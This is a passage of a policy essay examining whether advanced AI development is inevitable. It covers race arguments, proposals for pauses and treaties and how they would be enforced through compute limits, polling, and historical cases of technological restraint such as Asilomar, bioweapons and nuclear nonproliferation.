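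Leach's study makes this effect plausible but does not show that it occurred. It is one researcher's interpretation of public statements. Leach did not measure what the senators believed before the hearings, so the study cannot show that the industry changed their minds. Blumenthal may also have based his view on a count of the likely votes, and he may have been right.

A country that races because it is wrong about its rival can also go years without discovering the mistake. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb did so because they feared a German bomb, but Germany was nowhere near completing one.

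### When the race argument is fatalist

A start-up with thirty employees can do almost nothing about China's AI policy or Google's, so its founders may be right to say that others will build advanced AI whatever they do. This is a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than they would under an agreement. Overfishing is another example. A fisherman who stays in port leaves more fish for the others, but a government can sometimes save the fish by setting a quota for every boat.

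The race argument becomes fatalist when someone extends it from what one party can do to what all the parties could do together. On this view, somebody would build advanced AI despite any law, treaty or penalty, so discussing such measures is pointless. People who think an agreement would fail for a particular reason, such as the difficulty of detecting secret projects, are not fatalists, because better inspection methods could prove them wrong.

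One way to tell these positions apart is to ask a developer whether they would stop if every serious rival offered to stop in return. A developer who would accept faces a collective action problem. One who would carry on, because racing alone benefits them even more, wants to win and would have raced whatever their rivals did. A fatalist would say the offer makes no difference because someone is bound to build advanced AI anyway.

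The answer also depends on who is speaking. An engineer can reasonably treat the behaviour of foreign governments as fixed, but a president can't, because those governments base their decisions partly on what the president does, and the president can make them an offer. A company cannot bind its rivals, but it can ask a government to bind all of them. If the company regrets having to race, such a law would give it the outcome it says it prefers.

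## What do pause and treaty advocates mean by calling AI a choice?

When pause and treaty advocates call advanced AI a choice, they mean that governments could make and enforce the rule these advocates want, which would bind every serious developer at once. Few of them predict that governments will do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They thought it would work if governments adopted it straight away, but wrote that the political will for it "does not exist today". PauseAI, in *The Feasibility of a Pause*, urges people to join the campaign even if they think a pause "quite improbable".

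Advocates therefore claim that governments could halt AI if enough of them decided to. Someone who puts the chance of a halt at 5% can accept that. Refuting it would require showing that governments would fail even if enough of them tried. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Advocates reject both adjectives, but only "infeasible" bears on whether AI is inevitable.

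Most advocates also leave open whether superintelligence will come one day, but they deny that it has to come before anyone knows how to control it. Some politicians go further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September 2026 bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States.

### Four proposals

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would stop and for how long. PauseAI has published at least two versions of its treaty (PauseAI, 2024; PauseAI, 2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched a one-sentence statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives its text. The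 last proposal is MIRI's draft.

Three of them set a threshold for computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. PauseAI also counts parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| | **PauseAI's treaty** | **Conditional AI Safety Treaty** | **October 2025 statement** | **MIRI's draft agreement** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a halt** | More than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ operations, or expected abilities above about GPT-4's | AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable | Any attempt to develop superintelligence | More than 10²⁴ operations |
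| **Scope** | Training and release of general AI systems, but not narrow ones such as cancer scanners | Models above a computing threshold, and their developers' security and governance | Superintelligence only | Large training runs, large groups of chips, and research towards superintelligence |
| **Enforcement** | A new international agency, using chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers | Audits, overseen by an international network of safety institutes | None specified | A coalition led by the United States and China, using chip tracking, inspections and sanctions |
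| **End condition** | People know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | Presumably, the institutes no longer judge the risks unacceptable | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | A record of success in safety research, and agreement that its methods work |

PauseAI set its limit when GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was near the frontier. The 2025 version replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. GPT-4 scored about the same, and developers passed that level long ago. If governments adopted the text unchanged in 2026, companies could not train even a replacement for the models they already sell unless they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI also accepts that nobody may ever learn to make such systems safe, and says that in that case nobody should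 ever train them.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, companies could continue under supervision until somebody found a serious danger. This difference matters because tests of AI models are poor. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI safety institute, which says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher, Righetti, who notes that the tests cannot prove danger either. A model that answers biology questions correctly may still be no help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. With evidence this weak, the outcome depends largely on which side has to prove its case. A model whose safety is in doubt would probably go ahead under the conditional treaty, and would not under PauseAI's.

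Signatories of the October 2025 statement disagree about what it asks for. Stuart Russell said that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell has a point, since people don't call it a ban when governments require companies to test new medicines before selling them. But his description leaves out the requirement of public support, which has nothing to do with safety. The statement also doesn't explain how to tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government could not enforce it as written. Its brevity probably helped it attract signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

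Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to implement such a prohibition. Developers could train models freely below 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring up to 10²⁴, and could not go above that. By their estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, so models in wide use already exceed the limit. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, America would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money.

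### Why advocates think governments could enforce a halt

Software is easy to copy and hide, but the equipment that trains the largest models is not. Advocates build their case on this difference, and the MIRI draft gives the fullest version of it:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which draw a great deal of electricity and need large data centres.
2. Very few companies can make these chips. PauseAI points out that only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that only TSMC in Taiwan can manufacture the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory.
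3. Police and intelligence agencies would look for the chips that companies have already sold, using supply records, compulsory reports, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers.
4. Owners would have to keep their chips at monitored sites. Elsewhere, nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
5. Inspectors at these sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant parts on the chips might later do some of this work.
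6. Governments would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so officials could interview them and encourage them to report violations.
7. The coalition would deny chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement. It would impose sanctions on anyone who pursued superintelligence, and if those failed, it could disrupt the project by other means.

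PauseAI adds that only Nvidia designs the most advanced graphics chips. This support is weaker than it sounds, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself. The manufacturing bottleneck matters more, because a new chip designer still needs a factory.

The limits on chips and on training work together fairly well. If each of 16 chips does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations, so a small laboratory could not easily break the main rule in secret. But they would pass 10²², the level at which a developer needs approval, in about a week. Governments would probably miss many small violations and would have to rely on catching the large ones.

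### Cheating and walking out

The most obvious objection to a treaty is that a rival would sign and then cheat. Scher and colleagues expect China and America to suspect each other of hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration and want a compulsory search. They also reject the argument that the search is unnecessary because new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, since a secret project needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's total those are.

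Verification does not have to be perfect. Inspectors have to find projects large enough to matter before those projects succeed, which is easier than finding every chip. A government that hid 200 chips would have broken the agreement, but it could hardly use them to reach superintelligence before the rest of the world unless methods had improved enormously.

It is harder to check what people are doing with the chips they are allowed to use. Aaron Scher, who helped write the MIRI draft, acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), that it would be difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. A limit on the number of operations in a training run partly avoids the problem, since an inspector can measure the run's size without judging what the model might do. For medium-sized runs, Scher and colleagues want developers to use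 only methods from an approved list, so that an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors would still need to understand the field well enough to recognise an unfamiliar method.

A country might also leave the agreement openly, a problem that inspection does not solve. Because the draft lets existing data centres keep running, a government that left would already have the equipment and might need little time to build something dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep today's AI in use. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Under the draft, however, other countries would have to respond quickly, possibly by sabotaging data centres, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum feared could lead to war.

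Some people object that a government able to track every chip and question every researcher could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues agree, but answer that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom because a handful of people might control it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but it will not reassure someone who thinks that superintelligence is far off and that the surveillance would begin next year.

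### A halt in one country

Advocates disagree about whether one country should stop alone. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, PauseAI suggests that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough to stop the most advanced models, because China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind". That assessment is out of date, since *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by America and China together, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

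A halt by the leader alone might also do harm later. Suppose America is six months ahead and the most dangerous systems are two years away. If it stops now for six months, it gives up its lead while systems are still not very dangerous. When the dangerous ones arrive, its companies will have a rival right behind them and may not dare to spend an extra month on testing. Someone who takes the danger seriously could oppose a unilateral pause for this reason and still support a joint one.

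PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* warns that if one country stops, a less cooperative one may build AGI first, and proposes a treaty as the solution. But PauseAI's published proposal says that individual countries should pause "right now". The two positions are compatible only if a national pause would bring a treaty closer, perhaps by showing that America was serious, and PauseAI would have to argue for that. Some campaigners have concluded instead that countries should not pause alone. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*, a French report of protests in November 2026, describes about a hundred people outside OpenAI's offices calling for a treaty between America and China. One of them, a former software engineer, said that if America stopped alone, China would get ahead.

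This objection is much weaker against a joint halt, which keeps everyone's relative position roughly the same. But the parties could still ask why they should not wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that chips will spread further in the meantime. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control who *runs* it, which would require far more intrusive checks. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". These are good reasons to stop early, provided the other side stops too.

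PauseAI's 2025 text adds that no single country should be able to veto the treaty, though it also calls the involvement of America and China crucial. This condition is hard to meet, because a voting rule that stops a country like Belgium from blocking an agreement cannot make America or China take part. If either refuses, the other has little reason to stop.

### Knowledge and falling costs

Governments can control chips more easily than ideas. As researchers improve their methods, a developer needs less computing power to reach the same ability, so a limit that is strict today becomes loose within a few years. Advocates have known this from the start, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) includes an article under which governments would lower the limits over time.

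Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in about four years. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the improvement at about a factor of six each year, which would shorten the four years to two and a half.

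Governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips. But if they started with groups of 16 and cut the size to a third every year, they would be monitoring single chips within three years. PauseAI foresees a time when people could train a superintelligence on a home computer, and suggests restricting hardware improvements and the publication of efficient training methods, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting a few hundred data centres.

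The falling cost of using AI makes the problem look more urgent. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and in less than eighteen months the cost fell to 0.04 cents. These are the costs of using a model, not of training it, so they don't show that a limit on training will fail as quickly. They do support the argument for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model, because within a few years many people could afford to run it.

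In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually guessed too high. Scholefield and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI and a vetoed Californian bill both set their threshold at 10²⁶. A law with that threshold would therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world. The limit in MIRI's draft is a hundred times lower, but Kaplan's account still suggests that governments would be measuring compute, which has contributed less to progress than algorithms.

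Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the advocates' case. Researchers find better algorithms partly by testing them on large numbers of chips. If governments restricted the chips, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, so the estimates of threefold and sixfold may be too high under such an agreement.

Scher and colleagues don't rely on this and propose restricting the research itself. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that a halt would fail without it. They worry about sudden jumps as well as gradual progress. The transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. They also worry that someone will find a quite different way to build AI that needs few chips.

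Governments probably could not suppress research for decades. Testing a nuclear bomb requires uranium, but a researcher may be able to test a clever training idea on a permitted number of chips. The small number of experts makes research easier to suppress, but this advantage is shrinking because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. To stop that research, a government would have to control what people ask existing models to do, which is the kind of control Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid by acting early.

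This objection weakens the advocates' case the most. It suggests that a limit on computing power would be easier to maintain for several years than for several decades. Governments would have to use that time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, and they might not finish. But the objection doesn't show that a halt is impossible, since even an imperfectly enforced ban on research would slow progress, which is most of what advocates want.

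### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and roughly half of the public in several other countries would like a pause. The size of the majority depends on the question. The table draws on Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*; Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute; Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026); Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on a poll for Politico; and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

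| **Poll** | **What people had to answer** | **Result** |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, US, summer 2025 | Do you support a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette, US, autumn 2025 | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable |
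| Pew Research Center, US, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% at about the right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Irtafax, six Western countries, September 2026 | Is AI good enough already, so that a pause would be best, or should work on stronger models continue for the benefits? | 45% to 51% for a pause, 31% to 40% for continuing |
| Los Angeles Times, US, published October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

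Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause, and mentioned no drawbacks. When Politico's pollsters asked people to weigh a pause against the benefits of stronger AI, support was lower and opposition was about twice as high. The wording probably explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the polls covered different countries and were a year apart.

People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a September 2026 poll, reports that most Americans would slow AI down, very few would stop it completely, and most want their country to stay ahead of China. A government may not be able to act on all of these views, even though one person can hold them all. Irtafax reports that 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 favour a pause and 40% favour continuing, while nearly half say America should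 not fall behind even if that means taking risks. By contrast, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the same poll, reports that majorities in several other countries would accept falling behind if it made AI safer.

Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls support. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone in a survey except the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development. But in that survey, Bryson Gillette counted 16% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business or have it as quickly as possible, and another 16% whose views were ambiguous. The 64% who want to wait are still a large majority.

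In the same survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 23% expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. Many of the people who want developers to wait therefore don't expect them to. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, was worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks but saw nothing he could do about AI. "It's going to evolve," he said. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the idea that America has to build AI because China is building it.

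### From public support to a law

A majority can want a policy for years without getting it, as most Americans have with background checks on all gun sales. Voters may care more about other issues, while the companies that would lose money from the policy care about little else.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports proposals for a ban in Britain and the United States. The American bill, from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would also pause the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the department could review them, with prison sentences of up to twenty years for violations. In November 2026 the bill was still in committee in both houses.

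Landes also reports that voters passed about 33 local measures to restrict data centres in that month's elections, mostly because of noise and electricity bills. People can therefore block AI infrastructure near their homes, but the results are weak evidence of whether they would vote for a treaty. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but President Trump, who has refused a slowdown, can veto their bills and decides whether America negotiates with China.

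In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) sees little hope that the two countries will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now, because each seems to think it must overtake the other. He proposes an international body to set standards instead. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and working up to the full agreement. All this gives strong grounds for thinking that governments won't decide to halt AI soon, but it is consistent with the claim that they could.

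### How much of a choice is it?

Halting AI would require many people to make the same decision and keep to it, although calling AI a choice suggests that somebody is in a position to choose. A single government or company could build superintelligence, perhaps against everyone else's wishes, but a halt requires every capable country to hold back, because one that doesn't could endanger all the others.

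The difficulty grows the longer a treaty must last. If a treaty has a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year, it has only a 54% chance of lasting twenty years, even though governments could keep it going in every one of those years. An advocate can fairly answer that a treaty that collapses after ten years has still provided ten years to study the problem. That answer works for people who want a delay, but less well for those who want a permanent ban.

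The more careful advocates agree with many developers about how strong the pressure to build AI is. PauseAI calls the situation a tragedy of the commons, and Scher and colleagues call it a collective action problem. Both add that this pressure comes from other people's decisions and that an agreement can change it. The slogan that AI is a choice leaves the pressure out, and someone who hears only the slogan may conclude that the people in charge are merely greedy or careless.

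Even a conscientious president would find it hard to choose a halt. Share prices would probably fall at once, and opponents would accuse the president of handing the future to China. If the treaty worked, voters would have no way of knowing whether it had prevented a catastrophe.

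## What does the history of technology show about inevitability?

People often make the same invention independently at about the same time, which is the best historical evidence that technology follows a course nobody chose. Alexander Graham Bell filed for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in or around 1611. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) recounts that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 such cases in 1922. He adds that scholars had been rediscovering the pattern itself for at least a century and a half. Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, spells out the usual inference that if we could rerun history, the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

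The lists of inventions that several people made independently show that an invention rarely depends on a single inventor. But everyone on the lists was trying to succeed, as Hall and Héroult were with aluminium, so the lists are not evidence about what would happen if people agreed not to develop a technology.

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support of Mechanize's case but leave out his caveat that such inevitability holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". We hear about the scientists who made a discovery but seldom about those who worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many people must try before success becomes likely. Merton thought that if funders supported far fewer people working on a problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was defending duplicated research against officials who considered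 it wasteful, but his argument is just as useful to someone who wants to delay a discovery.

### How often inventors duplicate each other

Brian Potter, quoted at length in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), reviewed the history and concluded that multiple invention was "extremely common". He thinks the ideas behind inventions are often fairly obvious. Once people understood electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, drive motors or make light. Inventors facing the same problem also have the same materials to work with, so they tend to arrive at similar solutions.

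Matt Clancy is more cautious in *How common is independent discovery?* (New Things Under the Sun), because a list of examples cannot show how common something is. He collected studies that try to measure the rate. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that a rival beat about 2.5% of projects to publication. Structural biologists, who register a protein's shape before publishing it, duplicated each other in 2.9% of cases. Among American patents, the figure was only about 0.02%.

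Clancy and Potter disagree less than it seems from these numbers, because important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that if an idea is clearly going to matter, somebody else will probably have it too, but an idea whose importance becomes clear only afterwards may not occur to anyone else for decades. Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart during the Cold War. When contact resumed around 1990, a Harvard mathematician found that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

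The number of people trying to make a discovery can greatly affect how soon it is made. If the chance that someone makes it is 10% a year, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is about 12%. If a ban drove most researchers away and reduced the yearly chance to 2%, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years would rise to about 67%.

The rewards of advanced AI are about as easy to foresee as any could be, so a company that unilaterally stops pursuing it should expect others to continue. Some of the ideas that made it possible were harder to foresee. The Google researchers who designed the transformer were trying to improve machine translation, and if they had failed, it is hard to say how long it would have taken anyone to design something as good.

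### Civilisations that developed apart

Mechanize's other historical evidence is how much the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common before they met, including cities laid out in grids around public squares. Barnett and colleagues compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) but have nearly the same parts in both. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

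In reply, Drago lists societies that had the means to use a technology and didn't. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but didn't build carts, and neither did the Maya, although they built a nearly straight road over sixty miles long. Historians often say this was because they had no animals to pull them. Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that the Romans made a durable concrete whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years, and that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state.

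These examples are enough to refute a law that everyone develops the same things in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the narrower thesis that nobody can hold back a technology with decisive advantages. The Aztecs had no carts, steel or ocean-going ships and were conquered by people who had all three, as one would expect from Dafoe's mechanism of military and economic competition. Nor had anyone in Mexico considered carts and forbidden them as dangerous, so cases in which people deliberately held back a technology are better evidence.

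### Biologists who held back

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might carry new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the risk.

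The pause lasted about seven months and briefly delayed a few lines of research. It held because only a few laboratories had mastered the methods, their members knew one another, and most of them depended on public grants. Berg's group also asked for very little. They never proposed giving up genetic engineering, and by 1978 researchers in California had got bacteria to make human insulin. Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can stop while they work out how to proceed, but it isn't much evidence about whether they could have stopped for good.

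Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and nearly thirty years later nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it, though the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations has only a non-binding declaration. A norm can last a long time when hardly anyone wants to break it, and people have given up very little by not cloning humans. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried the same with women could expect many miscarriages and very sick babies. Most infertile couples can also use other treatments.

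Restraint can also survive a violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

### Weapons that countries gave up, or said they had

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that the weapons were reliable, and America already had nuclear ones. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from further American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 without an inspection system.

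The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Behind a civilian front called Biopreparat, tens of thousands of people worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax, and some of them used the new genetic methods that Berg's group had been careful about. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who left, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

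So the treaty failed for almost two decades to restrain one of the two countries that mattered most. It did better elsewhere, since no country today openly has a biological weapons programme and most have probably never had one. Soviet leaders could cheat because the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect their facilities. Inspections would have made cheating much harder, if not impossible, though biological work is difficult to inspect because a plant that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

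Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so, although these weapons are the usual example of a technology that nobody could stop. They have spread from one country to nine, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Sweden studied a bomb for years and dropped the idea in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart.

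Kennedy was warning of a danger rather than making a careful forecast, and governments acted partly because they shared his fear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. America protected its allies and threatened to abandon them if they built their own weapons. These measures failed with India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the treaty, and with North Korea, which signed and later left. They also came too late to stop the first five nuclear powers. The record therefore refutes the idea that every country able to build a decisive weapon will do so, but not the idea that at least one will.

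### The German bomb

The United States was the first country to build an atomic bomb, and it did so largely because it feared that Germany was ahead. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The American effort grew slowly at first, then expanded enormously from 1942 as the Manhattan Project.

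That same year the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. A small group of scientists kept trying to build a reactor but never got one to work. The Allies did not know this. Their first solid evidence came in November 1944, when an intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind. Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer that, since the Germans had no bomb, there would be no need to use the American one, and the officer replying that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

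The project continued, and only one scientist is known to have left it on grounds of conscience at that point. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one, and he resigned at the end of 1944. He later wrote that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. By then the government had spent heavily and employed over a hundred thousand people, and some of those in charge were thinking about the Soviet Union.

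Fear of a rival was thus enough to start the project, and by 1944 the project could continue without it. An AI company that makes the race argument may likewise find other reasons to continue if its rival turns out not to be racing, which should worry anyone who accepts that argument in good faith. The case is not a clean test, since America was still at war with Japan. It also doesn't show that the bomb was inevitable. Without the mistaken fear of Germany, America would probably have started later and spent less, and Soviet spies would have had less American design work to copy.

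### Profits that people left alone

Commercial technologies are a useful comparison, because developers expect to make a great deal of money from AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it might do to others. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. In Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, the lessons come mainly from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger:

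- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent climate damage worth $1–10 trillion. No country does it, and scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned them altogether, at a cost that may reach tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries.
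- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Researchers could have tested covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have saved more than a month. They ran no such trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa thinks social norms explain much of this, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they tend to refuse. Restrictions can also reinforce themselves. Opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but they block the experiments that could show this. American nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper around 1970, partly because companies built too few to learn how to cut costs.

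But norms can weaken quickly. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

The dollar figures make these cases look stronger than they are. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, but no company could charge everyone for it. Korzekwa calls this difficulty in capturing value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he expects AI companies to be able to keep more of the value they create. A better comparison would be a technology that could have made its owners as rich as AI might, and none of the three clearly qualifies.

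### Do substitutes explain restraint?

One can test Mechanize's claim that restraint depends on having a substitute by first checking whether people had a substitute and only then looking at what they did.

The criterion works for nuclear power and reasonably well for cloning, but badly for biological weapons. The Soviet Union broke the ban on them even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, which are about the best substitute a state could want. Most countries without nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute and, as far as anyone knows, kept to the ban.

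Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because most of the countries that could have built them did not. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Japan, West Germany and South Korea had a substitute in America's promise to defend them. This is a fair answer, though Sweden and Switzerland had no such promise. But if an ally's promise can replace a bomb, governments can create substitutes by agreement. A country might likewise give up advanced AI in return for a security guarantee, or for a share in the benefits of AI that others already have.

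Drago makes a related point about energy. Solar and wind power were poor substitutes for coal until governments subsidised them for decades, and they now compete on price. The world still burns a vast amount of coal, so it has not refused the technology, but the example shows that whether a substitute exists can depend on policy.

The substitutes criterion makes predictions, some of them wrong, so his complaint that nothing could refute Mechanize does not apply to it. The criterion becomes irrefutable only if its defenders find a new substitute each time somebody forgoes a technology, for instance by saying that Sweden's ordinary army was a substitute for a nuclear bomb.

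Barnett and colleagues also list failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s America tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. In all three cases the technology already existed, and governments were trying to control who had it or how they used it.

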